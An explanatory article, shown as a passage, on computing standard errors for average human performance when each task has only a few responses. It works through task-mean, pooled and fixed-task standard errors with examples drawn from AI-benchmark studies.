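# The standard error of average performance over tasks when each task has only a few human answers

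## Averaging over tasks that each have a few human answers

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would typically change if researchers repeated the study with new data. Textbooks usually introduce it with a single layer of data, such as one measurement on each of a hundred people. Many studies of human performance instead collect a few human answers to each of several tasks, average the answers within each task, and then average the results over the tasks. The choice of tasks and the choice of people both add uncertainty, because other tasks might have been easier or harder and other people might have answered differently.

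Averages of this kind are common in evaluating artificial intelligence (AI), where a machine's score is often compared with a human one. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 questions at random from each of nine AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. They recruited 117 people online, who gave 2,685 answers, or about ten per question. The questions covered topics such as irony, dark humor and moral permissibility, and each had an official correct answer. The share of human answers that matched it averaged 69.7% and ranged from 45% to 88% across benchmarks.

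The number of answers per question was about ten overall but varied by benchmark, with 4 on the benchmark of ambiguous stories and 22 on the one about dark humor. The 69.7% figure weights each benchmark equally. Weighting every answer equally would give roughly 70.8%, because benchmarks with more answers would count more.

A *task* is one item, question or job used to measure performance, and *n* is the number of tasks observed. A *response* is one human observation on a task, *m* is the number of responses per task, and a *respondent* is a person who gives a response. The *task mean* is the average of the responses observed on one task. In Ying and colleagues' study, *n* was 270 and *m* was about ten.

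### Attempts and ratings

A response can be a person's own attempt at the task. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 short questions to four people, who worked independently and without calculators, web search or AI. The questions were meant to be easy for people, and AI models had failed on them. Of the 1,260 attempts, 80.3% were correct. All four people answered correctly on 50.5% of the questions, and exactly three did on another 29.2%.

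A response can also be a rating of work by another person or an AI system. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists on the same simulated cases, without knowing which was which. All four gave the AI higher scores on average, but the gap ranged from 0.64 points for one rater to 2.34 for another. Ratings vary with the rater's standards, just as attempts vary with a person's skill and luck, and the arithmetic below applies to both.

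### Why the responses are few

Human answers are expensive to collect, which is the obvious reason that each task has only a few. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, recruited 24 experts to direct experiments on eight AI research tasks, with at least two experts per task. One attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing. (They kept the best attempt on each task instead of averaging, but averaging would have required the same attempts.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, but still had none for 21 of its 169 tasks and relied on the researchers' own estimates for those.

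Long tasks make human answers expensive even when wages are low. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) contains no controlled human baseline, but it estimates that one person per task would cost $4,950 for 110 tasks, at about three hours per task and $15 an hour. Ratings take less time, but a data set may need very many of them. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a data set of human ratings of AI-generated images and videos, cost about $150,000. Its test portion had an average of at least 12 raters per item and its training portion at least 3. The International Telecommunication Union suggests 15 raters per item, which the researchers considered impractical at that scale.

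The other reason is memory. A developer can put the same question to an AI model a hundred times, starting afresh each time, but people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) review meta-analyses of people who retake ability tests in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Scores rise on average by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical to the first, and by 0.22 to 0.23 when it is an alternate version. Gains remain noticeable after several years. A second attempt therefore measures performance after practice, which is usually not what the researchers wanted to measure.

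Some study designs require people who have never seen the task before. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested people on small games without instructions, where working out the rules is part of the challenge. For each game, ten members of the public had one attempt each, so another response would have required another person.

If each respondent answers a task only once, the data cannot separate lasting differences between people from day-to-day changes in one person's performance. Both contribute to the variation among responses to a task.

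Readers often cannot tell how many responses a published human score is based on. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without the number of participants. The paper's own online study had between 4 and 9 responses for each question under each viewing condition, with a median of 6.

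### Two stages of chance

We can think of the data as sampled in two steps. We first draw tasks at random from a larger pool, then draw human answers at random for each of those tasks.

For the first step, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions in an evaluation are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. This is partly true for Ying and colleagues, who sampled their 30 questions from each benchmark at random. More often, researchers write the tasks themselves or select them for some property, as Kelly and colleagues did. The random draw is then an assumption about how well those tasks represent others.

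For the second step we need the *true task mean*, the average that a task would show with unlimited responses from the same kind of people under the same conditions. This mean depends on the test conditions as well as the task. For example, all five people who read one of Kang and colleagues' image questions first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked solved it. Only one of six solved it after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds and then reading the question.

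With four responses, a task's mean can be far from its true value. If 75% of people can solve a task, four randomly chosen people will all solve it about 32% of the time, exactly three will solve it about 42% of the time, and two or fewer will solve it about 26% of the time. Kelly and colleagues dropped every task that fewer than three of the four people solved, so a task of this difficulty would have had about a one in four chance of being dropped because of sampling error alone.

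More responses per task reduce this second kind of luck but not the first. With a million responses to each of eight tasks, researchers would know the eight true task means almost exactly but would still have no direct information about the tasks they left out. Whether the standard error should include that uncertainty depends on the *target*, the quantity the analyst wants the average to estimate.

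### The basic statistical terms

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the *standard deviation* is its square root, which is in the original units. Ying and colleagues asked people to rate how supportive one sentence was, from 0 to 100. The ratings had a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 21.6, so a rating about 20 points from the mean was not unusual. For a response that is either a success (1) or a failure (0), the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. It is zero when everyone succeeds or everyone fails, and largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half.

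The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the average over imagined repetitions of the study. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but leaves the spread of individual responses about the same. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the standard error with the standard deviation of individual responses among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews.

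A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range around the average. For large samples, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target, provided the standard error was right for that target. An average of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05 gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.70. If the standard error should have been 0.10, the correct interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.80, which may well support a different conclusion.

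Two observations are *independent* if learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. The simplest formulas for a standard error assume independence, and whether it holds here depends on whether we already know the task.

### The law of total variance

The law of total variance splits the variation of a single response according to the two stages. Write *Y* for the response and *T* for the task that chance has picked. The *conditional mean* E[*Y* | *T*] is the average response once we know the task, and the *conditional variance* Var(*Y* | *T*) is the variance of the responses to that task. Then

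Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *T*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *T*)].

In words, the variance of a quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance.

A case with two tasks shows the law at work. Suppose that 80% of people can solve an easy task and 40% can solve a hard one. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick the task and gives it to one randomly chosen person. The overall chance of success is 0.60, so the variance of the response is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. We can reach the same number by way of the two parts:

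- The conditional means are 0.80 and 0.40. Each lies 0.20 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.20² = 0.04.
- The conditional variances are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the easy task and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for the hard one. Their mean is 0.20.

The sum is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, as it should be.

The law holds because the difference between a response and the overall mean equals the difference between the response and its task's true mean, plus the difference between that true mean and the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences and a cross term. Within any one task, the responses average to the task's true mean, so the cross term averages to zero. This leaves the averages of the two squared differences, which are the two parts of the law.

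The first part is the *between-task variance*, written τ², which measures how much the true task means differ from one another. The second is the *within-task variance*, written σ², which measures how much single responses to the same task differ, averaged over tasks. Wang, writing about AI models, calls the corresponding parts data variance and prediction variance. In the two-task case, τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.20, so five sixths of the variance of a single response arises within tasks, even though people fail the easy task 20% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time.

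Responses from different people can be independent *given the task* and still be related when the task is chosen at random. In the same example, suppose two people attempt the task the coin picked, and we don't know which task it was. Before either begins, each has a 0.60 chance of success. If the first person succeeds, the task is more likely to be the easy one, so the second person's chance rises to about 0.67. If we had known the task was the easy one, the second person's chance would have been 0.80 whatever the first person did.

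### Eight tasks with four responses each

A small invented data set illustrates the competing standard errors. It has *n* = 8 tasks and *m* = 4 responses per task, each a success or a failure. Suppose at first that each of the 32 responses came from a different person.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
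| Task mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The 32 responses include 18 successes, which gives an average of 0.5625. The average of the eight task means is the same because every task has the same number of responses.

The observed task means range from 0 to 1, but the true means probably differ by less, because some of the spread comes from chance in which four people answered each task. Perhaps everybody can solve task 1, or perhaps only three quarters of people can and all four who answered happened to be among them.

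An analyst can compute several standard errors for the average of 0.5625. The calculation can use the eight task means or all 32 responses, and it can include or leave out the chance variation from the choice of tasks. Analysts disagree about which standard error to report.

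## The case for using only the spread of the task averages

The simplest of the competing standard errors, the *task-mean standard error*, uses only the task means. It equals √(*S*²/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *S*² is the sample variance of the task means (the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by *n* − 1). In the example with eight tasks and four responses each, the squared distances sum to 0.969. The sample variance is therefore 0.969/7 = 0.1384, and the standard error is √(0.1384/8) = 0.132.

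This calculation doesn't use the number of responses per task, but it still accounts for the uncertainty in a mean of four answers. Chance in who answered increases the spread of the observed task means, so that spread already includes the uncertainty in each mean.

The argument assumes that the goal is to estimate average performance over a large population of tasks, and that the observed tasks are independent random draws from it. Miller adopts this assumption for AI evaluations because it lets researchers study the underlying skill that an evaluation is meant to measure. Wang takes the same view of most evaluations, but makes an exception for cases such as a driving test with public questions, where the goal is to learn those particular questions. An analyst who cares only about the observed tasks needs the fixed-task standard error instead, which excludes the variation from sampling tasks.

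### The variance of the average

The true mean of task *i* is θᵢ, and the mean of its *m* observed responses is *X*ᵢ. The target, μ, is the average of the true task means over the whole population, and the observed average is *A* = (*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ)/*n*.

Take one task and hold it fixed. Each response differs from θᵢ by a random error with variance σᵢ², which can differ from task to task. If the *m* responses are independent given the task, the variance of their sum is *m*σᵢ². Dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*², so

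Var(*X*ᵢ | task *i*) = σᵢ²/*m*.

Now let chance pick the task as well. The law of total variance applies to a task mean just as it does to a single response. The variance of the conditional mean is τ², the between-task variance. The mean of the conditional variance is σ²/*m*, because the within-task variance σ² is the average of σᵢ² over tasks. Together,

Var(*X*ᵢ) = τ² + σ²/*m*.

The last step averages over the tasks. If the *n* task means are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one of them divided by *n*:

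Var(*A*) = (τ² + σ²/*m*)/*n* = τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*).

Adding tasks reduces both parts, but adding responses per task reduces only the second, so the standard error cannot fall below τ/√*n* however many people answer.

Miller brought this formula into AI evaluation in 2024, drawing on older work on the design of experiments. There the responses are repeated answers from one AI model to the same question. In one worked case, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of that chance is 1/12, so τ² = 1/12. The average of θ(1 − θ) is 1/2 − 1/3, so σ² = 1/6, and the variance of the average is

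(1/12)(1 + 2/*m*)/*n*.

With two answers per question instead of one, the variance falls by a third. With four it falls by half, and with six by five ninths. Unlimited answers would lower it by two thirds, which would make the standard error about 42% smaller.

### Why the spread of the task means is enough

The formula for Var(*A*) contains τ² and σ², which are both unknown. The task-mean standard error does not require separate estimates of them, because *S*² estimates the sum τ² + σ²/*m* directly.

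To prove it, write *V* for τ² + σ²/*m*, the variance of one task mean. For any set of task means,

Σ(*X*ᵢ − μ)² = Σ(*X*ᵢ − *A*)² + *n*(*A* − μ)².

This comes from writing *X*ᵢ − μ as (*X*ᵢ − *A*) + (*A* − μ), squaring, and summing over *i*. The cross term is 2(*A* − μ)Σ(*X*ᵢ − *A*), which is zero because differences from an average sum to zero.

Next take the expected value of each part, meaning its average over imagined repetitions of the study. The left side has *n* terms, each with expected value *V*, so it comes to *nV*. The last term has expected value *n* × Var(*A*) = *n* × *V*/*n* = *V*. Subtracting gives

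E[Σ(*X*ᵢ − *A*)²] = *nV* − *V* = (*n* − 1)*V*.

Dividing by *n* − 1 gives E[*S*²] = *V* = τ² + σ²/*m*. On average, then, *S*²/*n* equals Var(*A*) exactly. (Its square root is slightly too small on average, which matters only when there are few tasks.)

The proof assumes only that the task means are independent and have the same mean and variance. It doesn't use the fact that *V* has two parts. So the responses can be ratings or successes and failures, their distribution can have any shape with a finite variance, and *m* can be any number, including 1.

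The task-mean formula is hardest to believe when each task has only one response, because a single answer doesn't show how much other people's answers to that task would have differed. Suppose 100 tasks have one response each and 50 of the responses are successes. It could be that everyone can solve half of the tasks and nobody can solve the other half, so that τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 0. It could also be that every response has a 50% chance of success, so that τ² = 0 and σ² = 0.25. The analyst cannot tell which situation is real, but the true standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05 in both, and the task-mean formula gives 0.05 too.

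Wang uses a version of the first situation to show that uncertainty remains even without noise in the answers. An AI model gives a fixed answer to each of 100 true-or-false questions and gets 50 right. The number it gets right still has a standard deviation of 5, because the test could have included other questions.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, reach the same conclusion. They ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under each of two prompts. They write that one run per problem is enough for an interval that covers new problems. Repeated runs are necessary only to learn how much of the variance comes from differences among problems and how much from noise between runs on the same problem.

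### Counting the noise twice

*S*² estimates τ² + σ²/*m*, so it already includes the uncertainty from both the tasks and the people. An analyst who mistakes it for an estimate of τ² alone may add σ²/*m* and count the uncertainty from the people twice. In the example, σ²/*m* is about 0.0417 (the next part shows the calculation). The sum is 0.1384 + 0.0417 = 0.1801, and the standard error becomes √(0.1801/8) = 0.150, which is 14% too large.

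The same confusion arises in psychology, where many experiments give each participant *K* trials and researchers average each participant's results. *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* explains that researchers often treat the variance of these averages as the variance of the participants' true means, which overstates the variance of the true means by σ²/*K*. Those researchers want to know how much people truly differ, so they should subtract σ²/*K*. The standard error of an average should include σ²/*K* once.

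Double counting matters more when noise makes up a larger share of *S*². In the worst case, all tasks have the same true mean and *S*² consists entirely of noise, so adding the noise again doubles the variance and makes the standard error 41% too large. With many responses per task, σ²/*m* is small and the mistake has little effect. It therefore affects studies of people more than studies of AI models, which can have dozens of runs per task.

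The same choice comes up with the bootstrap, a method that estimates a standard error by redrawing the observed data many times, with replacement, and measuring how much the average varies. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes two versions for data with several observations per subject. The cluster bootstrap redraws whole subjects and leaves their observations as they are. The hierarchical bootstrap redraws subjects and then redraws observations within each one.

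With tasks in the place of subjects, the cluster bootstrap corresponds to the task-mean standard error. The hierarchical bootstrap adds a fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of the within-task noise a second time, which is three quarters of it when there are four responses. For the eight tasks, the cluster version gives 0.123 and the hierarchical version 0.138. (The cluster version comes out below 0.132 because it effectively divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1. The difference disappears with hundreds of tasks.)

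Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used the cluster version for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each AI model attempted every task 20 times. To compute confidence intervals, the researchers redrew whole tasks, kept all 20 outcomes of each task together, and added no separate term for noise within tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 62.8% to 70.2%.

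In their appendix, they also give the two-part formula for the variance and suggest estimating it by substituting observed success rates for the true ones. Doing this in both parts would count the within-task noise twice. With 20 attempts per task, the effect is small, about 2% of the standard error for GPT-5.4.

### Separating the two variances

The standard error of the average doesn't require separate estimates of τ² and σ², but those estimates are useful for other purposes, such as planning a larger study. An analyst can get them from the same data if each task has at least two responses.

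The analyst first estimates the within-task variance, σ², by computing the sample variance of each task's responses, dividing by *m* − 1, and averaging over tasks. When each response is a success or a failure, the sample variance for a task with observed mean *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) × *m*/(*m* − 1). Dividing by *m* instead of *m* − 1 would understate σ² by a quarter when *m* is 4, so Miller makes this correction, as do Zhou and colleagues.

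In the example, tasks 1, 2 and 8 have a sample variance of zero because all four people did equally well on them. Tasks 3, 4, 6 and 7 each have 0.1875 × 4/3 = 0.25, and task 5 has 0.25 × 4/3 = 0.333. The sum is 1.333, and dividing by eight gives an estimate of 0.167 for σ². Subtraction then gives the between-task variance:

τ² ≈ *S*² − σ²/*m* = 0.1384 − 0.167/4 = 0.097.

About 30% of the variance of the observed task means is therefore noise from having only four answers per task. With unlimited answers to the same eight tasks, the standard error would fall from 0.132 to √(0.097/8) = 0.110.

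The zeros for tasks 1, 2 and 8 may well be too low, since four people can do equally well by chance, but the estimates for other tasks are too high often enough that the average over tasks is right in the long run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the same warning about AI models in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If a model succeeds on every observed run of a task, its estimated standard error for that task is zero, but its true chance of success may still be below one.

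Subtraction can produce a negative estimate of τ², even though a variance cannot be negative. Suppose exactly two of the four people solved each of the eight tasks. The task means would all be 0.5, so *S*² would be zero. The within-task variance would be 0.333, and the estimate of τ² would be 0 − 0.333/4 = −0.083. This can happen because *S*² and the estimate of σ² both vary by chance. When the true means hardly differ, *S*² will fall below σ²/*m* in roughly half of all studies. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. The task-mean standard error does not use this subtraction, so it cannot be negative, though *S*² can still be too small by chance.

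Zhou and colleagues got a positive estimate for all 16 of their models. Their problems separated clearly into ones a model could solve and ones it could not. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

With one response per task, the subtraction is impossible because the sample variance of a single response would require dividing by *m* − 1 = 0. As in the example of the 100 tasks, the data then determine only the sum τ² + σ², and every way of splitting that sum fits the data equally well.

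Relative to the differences between tasks, human answers can be much noisier than an AI model's runs. In Kelly and colleagues' questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, the overall success rate and the shares of questions solved by all four people or by exactly three imply a variance within questions (σ²) of 0.126 to 0.133 and a variance between questions (τ²) of 0.025 to 0.032. The first is roughly four to five times the second.

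### Treating every response as independent

Another common mistake is to use the *pooled standard error*, which ignores the tasks and treats all *nm* responses as independent. This makes the standard error too small. In the example, the sample variance of the 32 responses is 0.254, so the pooled standard error is √(0.254/32) = 0.089, about a third less than 0.132.

Responses to the same task are related because they share that task's difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu show where the missing variance goes by listing every pair of responses. The variance of a sum is the total of the *covariances* over all ordered pairs, where a covariance measures how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance of a response with itself is its variance. For the 32 responses in the example there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs:

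- 32 pairs match a response with itself. Each contributes τ² + σ² = 0.263.
- 96 pairs match two different responses to the same task. Each contributes τ² = 0.097.
- The other 896 pairs match responses to different tasks and contribute nothing.

The total is 17.71. Dividing it by 32² gives 0.0173, and the square root of that is 0.132, which matches the task-mean standard error. The pooled formula includes the 32 pairs but omits the 96, which contribute just over half of the total.

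The *intraclass correlation* puts the relation between responses on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variance of a single response that comes from differences between tasks,

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

and it is also the correlation between two responses to the same randomly chosen task. In the example it is 0.097/0.263 = 0.37. Dividing the true variance of the average by the variance that the pooled formula assumes gives

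[(τ² + σ²/*m*)/*n*] ÷ [(τ² + σ²)/(*nm*)] = (*m*τ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²) = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this ratio the *design effect*, a term Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Medical researchers use the same formula when they assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. In *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*, *m* is the number of subjects per group, and the researcher multiplies the required sample size by the design effect.

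For the eight tasks the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.37 = 2.10. The pooled formula therefore understates the variance by a factor of about 2.1, and the 32 responses are worth about as much as 15 independent ones. (The two computed standard errors, 0.132 and 0.089, imply a slightly larger factor of 2.18. With so few tasks, the pooled sample variance of 0.254 also falls a little short of 0.263.)

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes two extremes for patients sampled from medical practices. If patients in the same practice are no more alike than patients in different practices, the effective sample size is close to the number of patients. If all patients within a practice are identical, measuring more than one of them adds no information, and the effective sample size is the number of practices. Similarly, with *n* tasks and *m* answers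 per task, the effective sample size lies between *n* and *nm*.

Because the design effect grows with *m*, pooling becomes more misleading as the number of responses per task rises. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's chance of success uniformly between 0 and 1. Both calculations gave an average of 0.4825, but the standard error was 0.073 when they kept the task structure and 0.025 when they pooled the runs. Their figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.39, almost the same as for the eight tasks here, but with 20 runs the design effect exceeds 8. When they increased the runs to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the other levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks. Miller calls the pooled calculation inconsistent for this reason, meaning that more data would not bring it to the right value.

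Real AI models can have a much higher intraclass correlation. The median in Zhou and colleagues' study was 0.744, so with five runs per problem the formula predicts a pooled interval that is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99, and they measured 2.05. They used a hierarchical bootstrap for the comparison, and the noise it counts twice would account for most of the small gap.

Two models with nearly the same average can also have different standard errors. On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues reported 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points, and 65.4% for GPT-5.4 with a standard error of 1.63. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 106 on all 20. GPT-5.4 passed only 128 tasks and failed only 45 on every attempt, so its task averages were less spread out. Treating the 10,140 attempts as independent would have given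 a standard error of about 0.47 points for both models.

The correlation between answers to the same question may be lower for people. The figures for *Humanity's First Exam* imply a correlation between 0.16 and 0.20, which gives a design effect of about 1.5 or 1.6 with four people per question. Pooling those answers would give a standard error 18% to 21% smaller than the task-mean standard error, and counting the noise twice would give one 22% to 25% larger. With human data of this kind, adding a second noise term to be cautious can therefore produce as large an error as ignoring the tasks altogether.

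Another mistake is to apply the formula for single successes and failures, √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), to task means, which can be fractions. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula even for scores that could be fractions, and noted that this tends to make intervals too wide. For the eight tasks, the formula gives 0.175, roughly the standard error the study would have had with one response per task.

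The table compares the four calculations for the same average of 0.5625. The intervals use the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, which is somewhat too small for eight tasks.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled over 32 responses | 0.089 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Task means only | 0.132 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| Task means plus within-task noise | 0.150 | 0.27 to 0.86 |
| Success-or-failure formula applied to task means | 0.175 | 0.22 to 0.91 |

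### From model runs to people

The studies by Miller, Zhou, Li, Milletarì and their colleagues are about repeated runs of AI models. Most of the reasoning also applies to people, but the parts of the formula change meaning, and one assumption becomes much harder to satisfy.

For an AI model, σ² measures how much its results vary from run to run. For people, it also includes lasting differences in skill or strictness between respondents. The algebra is the same as long as each response comes from a new person chosen at random. The average then describes typical performance in the group the researchers recruited from, whereas a model's average describes only that model.

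The standard error based on the task means does not require the answers *within* a task to be independent. Suppose the four people who rate the same piece of work talk to each other before giving their scores. Their errors are then related, and the variance of the task mean is no longer τ² + σ²/*m*. But the proof above used only the variance of a task mean, whatever it consists of, and *S*² still estimates that variance correctly. Conversation within the groups would invalidate the separate estimates of τ² and σ², and therefore the intraclass correlation, but the task-mean standard error would remain valid for ratings made in that way. This is an advantage for human data, because researchers often cannot be sure that the people assigned to a task worked independently.

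People and models differ most in whether their results are independent between tasks. Researchers can run the same model on every task without making the results dependent, because they want to measure that particular model and each run starts afresh. A person who rates many tasks is equally strict on all of them. If the study happens to recruit strict raters, every task mean falls, and the spread of the task means doesn't reflect this. The eight-task example avoids this problem only because it assumes 32 different people.

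### When the task-mean standard error is complete

The tasks must be independent draws from the population that the target describes. Tasks that come in families, such as several questions about one text, break this condition, and deliberate selection can too. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems available instead of a random sample, and they call a wider population an idealization in their case. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The standard error measures only the variation from random sampling, so a biased selection can leave the average far from the target even when the standard error is small.

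Responses to different tasks must be independent. This usually means a nested design, in which each task has its own respondents.

Every task must carry equal weight, both in the average and in the quantity it estimates. The number of responses may differ between tasks without biasing *S*²/*n*, as long as it is unrelated to the tasks' difficulty and the analyst still gives each task mean equal weight. The formula no longer applies if tasks with more responses get more weight.

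Finally, the population must contain many more tasks than the sample. If the sample includes a large part of the population, the uncertainty from sampling tasks comes only from the tasks left out, and the task-mean standard error is too large. Survey statisticians have studied this condition in two-stage samples, which first draw units such as districts and then people within each unit. *Inference for two-stage sampling designs* (2018) notes that estimating the variance within every unit can be cumbersome for people who use survey data. It proves that a simpler estimator, which omits those variances, approaches the right value in large samples if one remaining component of the variance is negligible.

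*Coupling methods for multistage sampling* (2015) used 1,000 two-stage samples from each of several populations to test a simplified estimator of this kind and a bootstrap that redraws whole first-stage units. The simplified estimator was slightly too low and the bootstrap slightly too high. The errors tended to grow as the samples included a larger share of the first-stage units, but the bootstrap's variance estimate was never off by more than 4%.

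## The case for treating the tasks as fixed

Sometimes a claim is only about the tasks that people attempted. Examiners may want to know how well candidates do on an exam whose questions are already public, or an employer with a complete list of a job's duties may want to know how well people perform them. Nobody drew these tasks from a larger pool, and a repetition of the study would use the same ones. Only the human answers would vary by chance, so the standard error should count only the noise within tasks.

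The task-mean standard error is too large for such a claim. It includes the differences between easy and hard tasks, but those differences cannot make the average vary between repetitions if every repetition uses the same tasks.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat an AI benchmark as a fixed, finite population of questions and estimate a model's accuracy over that whole population. They point out that benchmark designers often include adversarial questions and edge cases, so the benchmark need not represent anything wider, such as what users ask. They also note that new models keep arriving and that data shift over time, which can break the usual assumption of independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions still has a clear meaning when that assumption fails.

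Treating the tasks as fixed also requires fewer assumptions. The analyst has to assume something about how respondents came into the study, but nothing about tasks outside it.

### The fixed-task standard error

Hold all *n* tasks fixed. Task *i* has *mᵢ* responses, each with variance σᵢ² around the task's true mean. If the responses are independent, the task mean has variance σᵢ²/*mᵢ*. The average *A* is the sum of the task means divided by *n*. If responses to different tasks are independent too, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*²:

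Var(*A* | these tasks) = (σ₁²/*m*₁ + … + σₙ²/*m*ₙ)/*n*².

The analyst replaces each unknown σᵢ² with *sᵢ*², the sample variance of the responses to task *i*. The square root of the result is the *fixed-task standard error*. When every task has *m* responses, the variance simplifies to σ²/(*nm*), which depends on the average within-task variance σ² but not on the between-task variance τ².

In the example with eight tasks and four responses each, the sample variances of the tasks add up to 1.333. Dividing by 4 gives 0.333, and dividing that by 8² gives 0.0052. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.072, compared with 0.132 from the task means. The 95% interval around the average of 0.5625 shrinks from 0.30–0.82 to 0.42–0.70. The narrower interval is for the average these eight tasks would have with unlimited responses, and it gives no information about a ninth task.

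The pooled standard error of 0.089 is too large for a claim about these eight tasks and too small for a claim about a wide population of tasks. Pooling counts the differences between tasks as part of the variance of a single response and then divides that variance by 32, which is wrong for both claims.

Fixed tasks can also have unequal weights. An employer might weight each task by the hours it takes. If the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is the sum of *wᵢ*²σᵢ²/*mᵢ*. Suppose task 5 takes half of the working time and the other seven share the rest equally. The weighted average is then 0.536 and its standard error is 0.149, twice as large as before, because half of the result depends on four people's answers to one task.

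Estimating the fixed-task standard error requires at least two responses per task, because one response gives no sample variance. The earlier example had 100 tasks with one response each and considered two situations. In the first, everyone can solve half of the tasks and nobody can solve the rest. In the second, every response has a 50% chance of success. The task-mean standard error was 0.05 in both situations, but the fixed-task standard error is 0 in the first and 0.05 in the second, and the data cannot show which situation is true. An analyst with one response per task can still report the task-mean standard error as a cautious substitute, because on average its square is at least as large as the fixed-task variance.

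With more responses per task, the fixed-task standard error shrinks toward zero. For the eight tasks, it would be about 0.036 with 16 responses per task and 0.014 with 100. The task-mean standard error would level off near 0.110, because it also includes the variation from which tasks were chosen.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (February 2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The researchers compared ways of estimating both, using simulations and the results of 22 large language models on three benchmarks.

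According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the task-mean standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than those from a method suited to that target.

The choice of target can therefore change whether two models differ significantly. NIST notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results can hold because one model can be reliably better on the benchmark's questions, while a different set of questions of the same kind might have favored the other.

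The size of the gap depends on how much tasks differ and on how many responses each one has. With *m* responses per task, the task-mean standard error exceeds the fixed-task one by a factor of about

√(1 + *m*τ²/σ²).

For the eight tasks the factor is 1.82. Zhou and colleagues ran AI models five times on each programming problem, and their median intraclass correlation of 0.744 implies a factor of about 3.9. For the human answers to *Humanity's First Exam*, four people per question and a correlation between 0.16 and 0.20 imply a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. The choice of target thus matters less for noisy human data with few answers per task, but a difference of a third is still too large to ignore.

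NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. It observes that evaluators often want to treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set, which makes generalized accuracy reasonable, and it asks them to state which accuracy they mean. (The report also fits mixed models, which can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy at the price of more assumptions.)

### A list of *N* tasks

Some claims cover more tasks than the researchers tested, but still a finite number. For example, a claim about one of the benchmarks that Ying and colleagues sampled covers all the questions in that benchmark, not only the 30 they drew. Survey statisticians usually sample from populations of known size, and their formula for this case connects the two views.

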